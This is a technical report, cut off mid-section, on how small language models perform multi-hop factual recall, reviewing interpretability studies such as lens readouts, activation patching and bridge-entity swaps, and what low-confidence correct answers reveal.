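# Multi-hop factual recall and low-confidence correct answers in small language models

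## What is multi-hop factual recall, and what is a low-confidence correct answer?

Multi-hop factual recall means answering a question by combining two or more facts that a language model learned in training. For example, to complete "The capital of the country where the footballer Pelé was born is", a model needs to know that Pelé was born in Brazil and that Brazil's capital is Brasília. Brazil appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that can write at length can name the country first, but if it must give the capital as its next word, it has to combine the two facts inside its layers, which is called latent composition.

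*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triplet of source entity, relation and target entity. A two-hop question chains two triplets, $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$, so that the target of the first is the source of the second. For example, a question asking for the capital of Pelé's country of birth chains (Pelé, country of birth, Brazil) and (Brazil, capital, Brasília). Each triplet is one hop, and the shared entity $e_2$, here Brazil, is the bridge entity. A correct "Brasília" does not prove that the model used Brazil as an intermediate step, since it may have memorised a direct link between Pelé and Brasília, called a shortcut.

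A low-confidence correct answer is a correct answer that the model ranks first but gives a low probability. For example, a model can rank Brasília above every other continuation and still give it a probability of only 30%. What we can infer from such an answer depends on what the probability measures.

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. In this report, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Much of the detailed work on recall uses models near the top of that range for practical reasons. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because smaller ones got too few of the study's time-dependent facts right and larger ones needed too much computation. The experiments take about 150 times the computation of ordinary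 prediction.

### From tokens to a probability

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, for instance, and Llama-3-8B has 32. Every layer reads a token's vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

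$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP block (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads, each with its own weights for how much to take from which earlier token. The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time, and many researchers regard it as a store of facts that the right input vector unlocks.

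A token's vector can only draw on that token and the ones before it, so at "Pelé" the model has processed "The capital of the country where" but not "was born". The layers run once, in order, so layer 5 can't use anything layer 20 computes about the next word.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector of the final token by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

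$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary has only four tokens. The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit if only Brasília's rises | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brasília | 2.0 | 30% | 5.0 | 90% |
| Rio | 1.9 | 27% | 1.9 | 4% |
| São | 1.7 | 22% | 1.7 | 3% |
| the | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 | 3% |

Brasília comes first in both cases. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio of any two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. A lead of 0.1 makes the top token about 1.1 times as likely as the next one, and a lead of 3.1 makes it about 22 times as likely. The GPT models that Geva and colleagues studied have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so an even spread would give each token a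 probability of 0.002%. A token with a probability of 30% is therefore strongly preferred to nearly all the others, though it may be only weakly preferred to two or three of them.

### Rank, probability, correctness and calibration

Rank, probability, confidence and correctness are easy to confuse. A token's rank is its place when tokens are ordered by probability, and the top-1 answer is the one whose first token ranks first. A token's probability is the share the softmax assigns to it. Confidence, unless stated otherwise, means the probability of the first token of the model's answer. Correctness depends on the facts, so "Brasília" is the correct answer for the capital of Brazil even if the model gives it a low probability.

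Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 30% should be correct ($P(\text{correct} \mid p = 0.3) = 0.3$). One correct answer at 30% is therefore not a sign of bad calibration, because a calibrated model also gets about 30% of such answers right. If 80 out of 100 such answers were correct, the model would be underconfident at that level, but you can't tell this from a single question.

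The text a model prints may not show the difference at all. Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so a model that ranks Brasília first prints it every time, whether its probability is 30% or 90%. If tokens are drawn at random according to their probabilities, a model that gives Brasília 30% prints it about three times in ten.

Measuring only the first token can also make different answers look the same. Geva and colleagues count a prediction by its first token even when that token is a fragment, such as "Wash" for Washington, which may begin several names. Niwa and colleagues dropped every pair of competing answers that began with the same token, because both answers would have the same logit.

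Researchers studying recall usually keep only the questions a model answers correctly. Both Geva et al. and Niwa et al. did this without requiring a minimum probability, so they would keep a correct answer of "Brasília" whether the model gave it a probability of 30% or 90%. Findings from such studies about how models produce correct answers therefore average over confident and low-confidence cases, and applying them to low-confidence answers alone is an inference.

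### How a model recalls a single fact

Explaining how a model combines two hops requires an account of how it handles one. The standard account comes from Geva and colleagues, who examined about 1,200 questions in each of two models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Both models are old, so the figures are dated, but later work still starts from the same outline. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" illustrates this account.

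Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the person a sentence is about. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises earlier findings that the early attention layers gather the parts of a name into its last token. The lookup that follows has to respond to the combination, since Tim Duncan and Michael Jordan both played basketball but someone named Michael Duncan may not have. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to reverse-engineer factual recall down to single neurons.

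Next, the early MLP blocks add attributes of the man to the vector at "Jordan". The word "sport" comes later in the prompt, so these blocks cannot use it to select the relevant attribute, and they add others, such as Chicago, along with basketball. Geva and colleagues measured this by reading the subject's vector as a list of words at each layer and counting how many of the top 50 also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". Switching off the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

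Meanwhile the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the last token of the prompt. The evidence here is attention knockout: Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered it by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and did so at later layers. The relation arrives before the subject does. (These are relative drops in probability. A fall of 60% from 0.90 leaves 0.36, which can still rank first.)

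Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute. The last token's vector now encodes that the answer should be a sport, the vector at "Jordan" encodes many attributes, and the heads write "basketball" into the last token's vector. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the questions, the final answer ranked first in the attention output of at least one layer when that output was converted to a ranking of words. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads select and amplify an attribute rather than just copy the top-ranked word. The MLP blocks at the last token also ranked the answer first for 31.3% of questions, including some of the same ones.

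### What newer work confirms and changes

Good evidence supports this order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested it in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters by transplanting vectors between prompts. The relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity did, a gap of 31 to 44% of the network's depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, the relation took hold at the last token around layer 6 and the entity around layer 18. Information about the entity was present from the start, but at the entity's own token. In the early layers, swapping the vector at that token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for the last token's vector. In later layers, the proportions reversed. The handoff is the layer where the answer stops depending on the entity's token and starts depending on the last token, and in Llama-3-8B it came at layers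 20 to 22.

To find how early an attribute is available at the entity's token, Hochman and colleagues froze the entity's vector at a given layer in Llama 3.1 8B, so that later layers couldn't develop it further. The earliest layer at which they could freeze it and still get a correct answer was, on average, between layers 4 and 5. In Qwen3 8B it was about layer 8. Compared with Agarwal's figures for the closely related Llama-3-8B, the Llama result suggests that a fact is available at the subject token some fifteen layers before the prediction at the last token settles on it. This number is rough because the two studies used different prompts and slightly different models. The delay is harmless for a one-hop question, but a second hop has to fit into the layers that remain.

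There is less agreement on where models store facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the early MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention contributed more at the last subject token. Their methods initially gave conflicting results for the Qwen models. Restoring the early attention outputs in a corrupted run helped a great deal, but cutting those outputs hardly hurt, and the results agreed only after a stronger intervention set the outputs to zero. The models in their main comparison have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. I would not rely much on the exact split between attention and MLP layers, but evidence from GPT models alone is not enough to establish where small models store facts.

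Hochman and colleagues go further and doubt the popular idea that a fact is stored in one place, such as "layer 6". For 2,000 prompts per model, they searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the entity before the model can answer. The sets contained several layers, which were often not consecutive (in 33.1% of cases for Llama and 78.6% for Qwen). For about four in five facts, they also found a different set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network.

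Recall can also involve choosing between stored answers. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has more than one correct completion unless the prompt gives a year, so Niwa and colleagues studied prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the first, the year changes the vector at the player's name, and attention heads then read that vector. In the second, the last token attends to the year directly, and MLP blocks in the upper layers turn this into a preference for the right club. The two contributions are roughly additive. In three of the four models, the gains from each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from both together. In 73 to 82% of the cases where either route helped, both did.

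Niwa and colleagues also found that changing the relation changed which attention heads read from the subject. When they removed what the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation read from the subject, the correct answer was no longer the top prediction in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for comparable random heads. These results are all for English prompts with the year in front. In the Pelé question, the words "The capital of the country where" also come before the name, so they could affect the vector at "Pelé" in a similar way, but the study did not test two-hop questions.

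Popovič and Färber (2026) review this literature in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* and describe retrieval as several mechanisms that add together across the subject, relation and last-token positions. This description is consistent with low-confidence correct answers. If an answer's logit is a sum of partial contributions, and competing answers also receive contributions, the top answer can lead by a wide or narrow margin.

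### Four tools for looking inside

The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens. It applies the model's own output step to the vector from, say, layer 15, skipping the remaining layers. Geva and colleagues obtained their lists for Joe Montana this way. The method takes little compute and needs no training, but it assumes that vectors in the middle of the network use the same coordinates as vectors at the end. Geva and colleagues caution that it only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

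The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, corrects for that assumption. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it with a matrix for each layer $\ell$,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The derivative measures how a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would shift the final-layer vector at the same token or any later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts keeps the typical effect and removes effects specific to one context. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. Because the average includes effects on later tokens, the J-lens can detect a word the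 model is disposed to produce later, which makes it well suited to finding an unstated bridge entity. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

Patchscopes uses the model itself to put a vector into words. Biran and colleagues recorded the vector of one token at one layer while the model processed the two-hop question. Then they gave the model a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) that ended in a bare "x", and replaced the vector at "x" with the recorded one. The model continued the pattern, and if it wrote "Brazil" and a description of Brazil, the vector encoded Brazil. This method can recover names that span several tokens, and it works at some early layers where projecting the vector onto the vocabulary finds nothing. The test is lenient, because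 Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted one match as a success. In a 32-layer model, that gives each vector roughly a hundred chances.

Activation patching tests whether a vector inside the model affects its answer. In Agarwal's version, the model processes a donor prompt, "The capital of Japan is", and the experimenter copies the last token's vector at some layer into the same place in a run on "The capital of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", that vector carried enough information to determine the answer. If the donor prompt is instead about the language of France, a change from "Paris" to "French" shows that the patch transferred the relation. To check that the patch had not just copied a finished answer, Agarwal also used a donor prompt about the language of Japan. At the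 middle layers where relation transfer peaked, the output was still "French" in 79 to 86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%. Patches in the last layers overwrite almost anything, so a success there is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Readable and used

The two lenses and Patchscopes show what someone can read in a vector, but not whether the model uses it. A model can leave readable information unused, and it can use information that these methods fail to read.

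A fact can be readable from a model's internal activations without affecting its output. Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers (probes) to recognise the relation in a sentence from the contributions of individual attention heads, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes reached 91% accuracy with five relations to choose from and five examples of each. They say that their analysis of which heads and words mattered explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear readout recovers the answer from the subject's vectors better at later layers than at layer 0. This supports the idea of gradual enrichment, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the information the readout recovers.

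A model can also use a fact that a given tool fails to find. Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes along the layers that their interventions had shown to be necessary, and recovered the entity's full name in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, even though the models answered these questions correctly. The low rates may be partly because most of those layers are early in the network. Still, failing to read out a bridge entity is weak evidence that it is missing.

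Interventions are better evidence of use. When Hochman and colleagues overwrote the entity's finished vector with one from a different entity, the correct answer disappeared in more than 94% of cases, so the model needed that vector. But the vector was often not enough on its own. For Llama, supplying only the finished vector, with another entity's data in all the earlier layers, restored the answer in just 55.5% of cases. The backup sets of layers work when an experimenter forces the computation through them, but Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model ever uses them in an ordinary run.

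## Does a small model work out the middle fact before it answers?

A small model can work out the middle fact before it answers. In the cases researchers have tested most closely, changing that fact inside the model usually changes the answer to match. But nearly all of these cases are questions about capitals, and a direct link between the subject and the answer may be active at the same time.

Much of the evidence comes from variations on one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin and the bridge entity is Texas.

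### The Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model released in October 2024. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so it may well have more than 8 billion parameters. The study is relevant here because later work on small models copied its design.

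Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that uses 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. The full graph is too large to read, so they removed the features with little influence and grouped the remaining ones that had related meanings.

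In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features together promote Austin. The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. Similar substitutions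 worked with places that are not U.S. states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The Sacramento result is good evidence that Claude used Texas on this prompt, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed or how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones.

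### The same question in Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B is an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Anyone can inspect its graph for the Dallas prompt in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a tool for exploring the features of open models. Neuronpedia also showed that activating a California feature on this prompt changes the output to Sacramento, so the substitution works on at least one prompt in a model that is certainly small.

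In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 two-hop questions about capitals. The bridge entity, or middle step, was a U.S. state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Sorting the features of one question's attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so they had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features. This procedure found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the researchers found such features themselves, and in one there were none among the features they had kept.

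GPT-5 mini had access to the question and Gemma's three most likely next words when it sorted the features, which could have biased it towards finding a Texas group. Patel and colleagues therefore also changed the strength of the groups. Switching a bridge group off lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its strength raised it, so the features affect the answer even if their labels are imperfect.

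This happened both on questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly and on questions it got wrong. So on at least some of the wrong ones, the model had features for the right state or country, and these raised the probability of the right capital, but not enough for the model to give it as the answer. The experiment also shows that artificially changing the strength of the bridge changes the probability of the answer, but Patel and colleagues did not measure whether questions with a naturally stronger bridge get more confident answers.

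Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, compared the Dallas and Oakland cases in the same model. Features in the early layers mostly carried over between the two cases (a 64% transfer rate), while features that promote a particular answer appeared later, around layer 16 on average. This is consistent with general processing followed by a specific answer, but it provides little evidence on whether the model works out the middle fact. The evidence is correlational, and the paper lists the prompts as "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of California is", which name the state and so need only one hop.

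### Reading the state in Gemma-3-4B-it

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the most detailed test on a small model, Gemma-3-4B-it, which has about 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 U.S. prompts, which asked for the capital of the state containing a city, and 30 of 51 world prompts, which asked for the capital of the country containing a city. In most of its errors, it gave the middle fact, the state or country, instead of the capital (Florida for Tampa, Switzerland for Zurich). In others it repeated the city.

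On the correctly answered prompts, Zahedi and colleagues read the vector at every token and layer with both the logit lens and the J-lens. They counted a word as readable if it was among a lens's top five. At the city's token, the state became readable with the J-lens at layer 7 and the country at layer 15 (both medians). With the logit lens, the state became readable only at layer 22 and the country at layer 24. As a control, they looked for the state from a different question, such as California for Dallas, and it never entered the top five of either lens at that token.

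The gap is large because "Texas" is not a likely next word after "the state containing Dallas", and only the J-lens accounts for words the model may produce later. A researcher using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that the model works out the state only near the end.

At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, both words appear in much later layers. In the U.S. items, the J-lens read the state at a median of layer 23 and the capital at layer 27, and the state came before the capital in 92% of items. A state from another question was readable at this token in at most 16% of items at any layer.

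### Swapping the state

Zahedi and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what the lenses read. Suppose $h$ is the vector at the Dallas token, $d_{\text{old}}$ is the direction for Texas and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the direction for California, both of length 1. They replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}} + s\,|h \cdot d_{\text{old}}|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product $h \cdot d_{\text{old}}$ measures how much of the vector points towards Texas. The formula removes that part, adds $s$ times as much of California, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The two-hop experiment used $s = 4$. The directions depend on the lens. For the logit lens, a word's direction is its row in the unembedding matrix. For the J-lens, it is the change at that layer that, on average, most raises the word's score at the output.

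A swap counted as successful if the model answered with the capital of the new state or country.

| Edit | U.S. | World |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city token, J-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city token, logit lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| The city itself, such as Dallas to Oakland | 65% | 85% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0% |
| State or country at the last token, J-lens direction | at most 8% | at most 22% |

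The 92% is for 40 pairs of U.S. questions at layer 21 (95% confidence interval 82 to 100%), and the 98% is for world questions at layer 18 (92 to 100%). The swap worked about as often as copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other city. Replacing the state worked better than replacing the city. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that later processing reads the state, not the city's name, from the Dallas token.

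Activation patching, which copies whole vectors from one run into another, also located the handoff. Copying the city token's vector from the Oakland question into the Dallas run changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the last token's vector had no effect up to layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 on. A one-hop test on the same model gave five examples of countries and capitals and then asked about Russia. In that test, the "Russia" token stopped affecting the answer at layer 22, three layers earlier. A later handoff in the two-hop question would be expected if the second hop needs extra layers, but the prompts also differ in format, so not all of the three-layer difference can be attributed to the extra hop.

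The swap at the last token is the most surprising result. On the Dallas question, "Texas" is the J-lens's top word there at layer 25, yet swapping it for California does not produce Sacramento. The model answers "California". So the edit does have an effect, but the state at the last token seems to act as a candidate answer and not as an input to the second hop. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city token. This may also help explain the model's errors. If a copy of the state reaches the last token and competes with the capital, it will sometimes win, and the model will answer "Florida" to the question about Tampa. (They did not test this explanation.)

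Taken with the standard account of one-hop recall, the result suggests that the model adds the state to the vector at "Dallas" and that later components look up the state's capital at that position, much as they would if the prompt had named Texas.

### Shortcuts for world cities

The results for world cities appear to contradict each other. In 77% of the world items, the J-lens reads the capital at the same layer as the country or earlier. Zahedi and colleagues point out that a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern. But swapping the country redirected 98% of answers, and it should have had no effect if the model used only that link.

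The 77% describes the order in which words become readable at the last token, while the swap changes the city token. If the model has already looked up the capital at the city token, or looks it up as attention heads read from that token, the last token's vector can receive the capital without first receiving the country. In that case, the order in which words become readable at the last token doesn't reliably show the order in which the model computed them.

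The same problem affects the U.S. items. The last-token swaps indicate that the model hardly uses the copy of the state at that token to find the capital, even though the state can be read there before the capital in 92% of the items, as expected if the model worked in two steps. The order at the last token is therefore weak evidence both for two steps in the U.S. items and for a shortcut in the world items.

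The swap is better evidence. It shows that the country in the city token's vector is enough to control the answer at layer 18, but not that the unedited model depended on the country, because the edit adds the new country at four times the strength of the old one. If a memorised link from Zurich to Bern gave Bern a moderate boost, an unusually strong signal for Japan could outweigh it and still change the answer to Tokyo. A success rate of 98% is thus compatible with a shortcut that contributes to every original answer.

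A better test for a shortcut would be to remove the country without replacing it. If the model still answered correctly, it would have either a route that didn't need the country or a copy of the country that the edit had missed. Replacing the city worked more often for world questions (85%) than for U.S. ones (65%), which hints at a shortcut because a memorised link would start from the city. But later layers could also work out the new country from the new city, so the city swaps don't establish whether the model uses a shortcut.

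The most likely explanation is that Gemma-3-4B-it has both routes for many world cities, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for Dallas. Some of its confident answers may depend a good deal on the shortcut.

### Could the model just add "French" to "capital"?

A rival explanation is that the model needs no second lookup. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" might activate a general direction for Frenchness, and "capital city" might activate a direction for being a capital. If the vector for Paris is roughly the sum of the two, the model can reach Paris by adding them in parallel, without identifying France and then looking up its capital.

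An invented example shows why this is hard to rule out. Let $f$ (French), $g$ (German), $c$ (capital) and $k$ (country) be four unit vectors at right angles to each other. Paris is $f + c$, France is $f + k$, Berlin is $g + c$ and Germany is $g + k$. The prompt produces the vector $f + c$, and each word's score is its dot product with that vector. The table uses the MicroLens swap formula.

| Word | Score before any swap | After France → Germany ($s = 2$) | After Paris → Berlin ($s = 1$) |
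|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Berlin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Before the swap, the model answers Paris without using France to look it up. France is partly readable because it shares the direction $f$ with Paris. Swapping France for Germany changes the answer to Berlin, as it would in a model that worked in two steps. Neither a readable middle fact nor a successful swap is enough to rule out that the model answers without this lookup.

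The last column suggests a way to tell the two apart. In the additive model, swapping the answer works at least as well as swapping the bridge, and at the same layer. In a model that works in two steps, there should be a range of layers where swapping the bridge works but swapping the answer does not, because the model is already using the bridge but has not yet computed the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this comparison for Anthropic's Claude models. One of its prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the J-lens. When they swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tested swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each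 replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They then compared swapping the bridge with swapping the answer over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Among successful trials, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The additive explanation does not predict this gap. The gap also counts against the simpler worry that the vector for "spider" contains some "8" and the swap works by adding part of the new answer.

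Another experiment in the same work checked that the result did not depend on how the J-lens defines a concept. The researchers built a separate vector for each bridge by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same bridge in different ways. They split this vector into a part that the J-lens can express and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers on 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, or 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the J-lens part. So most of what the model represents about the bridge has little to do with how it gets from the bridge to the answer.

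Not all of the swaps are evidence against the additive explanation. The researchers also swapped France for China in prompts that name France and ask about its capital, language or continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. That is evidence of a reusable representation, but adding "Chinese" to "capital" or to "language" would have the same result. Arithmetic provides stronger evidence. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only in the last layers. It is hard to see how adding associations in parallel could produce that sequence. However, this is indirect evidence about how a small model recalls capitals, because it comes from a large model doing arithmetic.

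An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic raised the additive explanation but thinks it unlikely, mainly because of the gap between the two kinds of swap. In the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge on some prompts, so the additive explanation remains possible for those prompts.

Zahedi and colleagues did not report the same comparison for Gemma-3-4B-it, so there is no direct test in a small model. Their logit lens results offer some indirect evidence. One version of the additive explanation places the sum in the unembedding, where the row for Austin would be roughly the row for Texas plus a "capital" direction. If so, swapping Texas for California along those rows should work well. At the city token, that swap succeeded in only 38% of U.S. pairs and 25% of world pairs, far below the J-lens swap. This result makes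 that version less likely for Gemma-3-4B-it, but the model could still add the parts in other directions, which the J-lens would pick up. It is fairly safe to conclude that a small model represents the bridge and that the bridge controls the answer. The model probably gets from the bridge to the answer by a separate lookup, but that is less well supported.

### An earlier reading with the R-lens

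The J-lens may also make the first hop look later than it is. Its early readings are noisy, probably because errors build up in the backward calculation of its derivatives. The R-lens, a recent modification, simplifies this calculation, for instance by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. It doesn't change how the model runs.

On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed Japan at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only in layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked Italy first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. A late or missing J-lens reading is therefore poor evidence that a model has not yet worked out the middle fact. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the state may be available at the city token well before layer 7, and the country well before layer 15.

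Readings from very early layers need some caution too. "Sushi" and "Japan" often occur together in text, so a trace of Japan in layer 2 could be a loose association rather than a completed first hop. To test whether the readings matter, the R-lens developers removed the bridge's direction at the second-to-last token on 30 two-hop questions and measured how far accuracy fell. In nearly all the models they tried, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. This test deletes the bridge without adding another, so it is better evidence than a swap that the models depend on the bridge.

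But the improvement grows with model size, and the smallest models compared showed none. For small models, the R-lens is mainly a reason to doubt exact layer numbers.

### Single-token words and correct answers

Zahedi and colleagues kept only items whose words fit into a single token. This excludes New York as a state and South Korea as a country. It may also favour well-known places, because common names are more likely to have a token of their own. A model may work out the bridge less reliably when its name is rare or made of several tokens.

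A lens can also miss a word that the model is using. In another part of the MicroLens study, the model had to give the opposite of a word or translate it into French. Swapping the word with the J-lens worked in at most 7% of pairs, while copying the whole vector worked in 80 to 88%. The vector clearly held the necessary information, but the J-lens could not read it in time, apparently because many of these words have several meanings and the lens averages over contexts. The J-lens works much better for place names, but it may work less well for numbers. In the Claude experiments that replaced a concept named in the prompt, swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The success rates for capitals may therefore not apply to a question whose bridge is a year or a quantity.

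The restriction to correct answers matters more for anyone interested in confidence. Gemma-3-4B-it answered 54% of the U.S. prompts and 59% of the world prompts correctly, so the swap rates of 92% and 98% cover little more than half of the questions. On the rest, the model may have represented the bridge less clearly, or represented it well and failed at the next step. Patel and colleagues included wrong answers, and their results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that the second explanation is at least sometimes right.

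Zahedi and colleagues did not separate high-confidence correct answers from low-confidence ones, and neither did the earlier recall studies. They do report probabilities for the Dallas question, where Gemma-3-4B-it gave Austin 92% before the swap and Sacramento 89% after it. A correct answer at 30% may come from the same process with a weaker bridge or from a different process, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

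## Does the model settle on one middle fact or keep several in play?

In the middle layers of a small model, researchers can often read several candidate bridges at once, such as Austria, Germany and Hungary for a question about the capital of a composer's country of birth. Whether the model uses more than one of them is much less certain. If it does, a low-confidence "Vienna" could simply reflect uncertainty about the country. But uncertainty about the country can occur without uncertainty about its capital, and vice versa, and a lens can show several countries even when the model uses only one.

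### Several countries at once

The main evidence that models keep several middle facts in play at once comes from *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024), which tested Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born. The 14 types of question asked for the country's capital, currency, calling code, name in Russian and so on. Each prompt ended with words like "The capital is", so that the next token should be the answer.

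They used the logit lens to record the logits of 117 country names at every layer. After the middle of the network, the logits of several countries rose together. The most relevant country sometimes ranked first among all tokens, although completing the sentence with a country, as in "The capital is Austria", makes no sense. In later layers, the countries' logits fell and those of the possible answers rose.

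Their explanation is that the first hop produces a distribution over countries, and the second hop works on all of them in parallel. They illustrate this with a question about the first letter of a banana's colour. If "yellow", "brown" and "green" are active in the middle layers, and "y", "b" and "g" then become active in the same order, it is hard to argue that "y" came straight from "banana".

To test this idea, they modelled the second hop as a single matrix:

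$$\vec{A_2} = Q_2\,\vec{A_1}$$

The vector $\vec{A_1}$ lists the 117 country logits at one middle layer, and $\vec{A_2}$ lists the logits of the possible answers at the last layer. The matrix $Q_2$ depends only on the type of question. For capitals, it should turn a high logit for Austria into a high logit for Vienna, whoever the question is about. Shalev and colleagues fitted the matrix by linear regression and tested it with five-fold cross-validation. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the final logits that the prediction accounts for.

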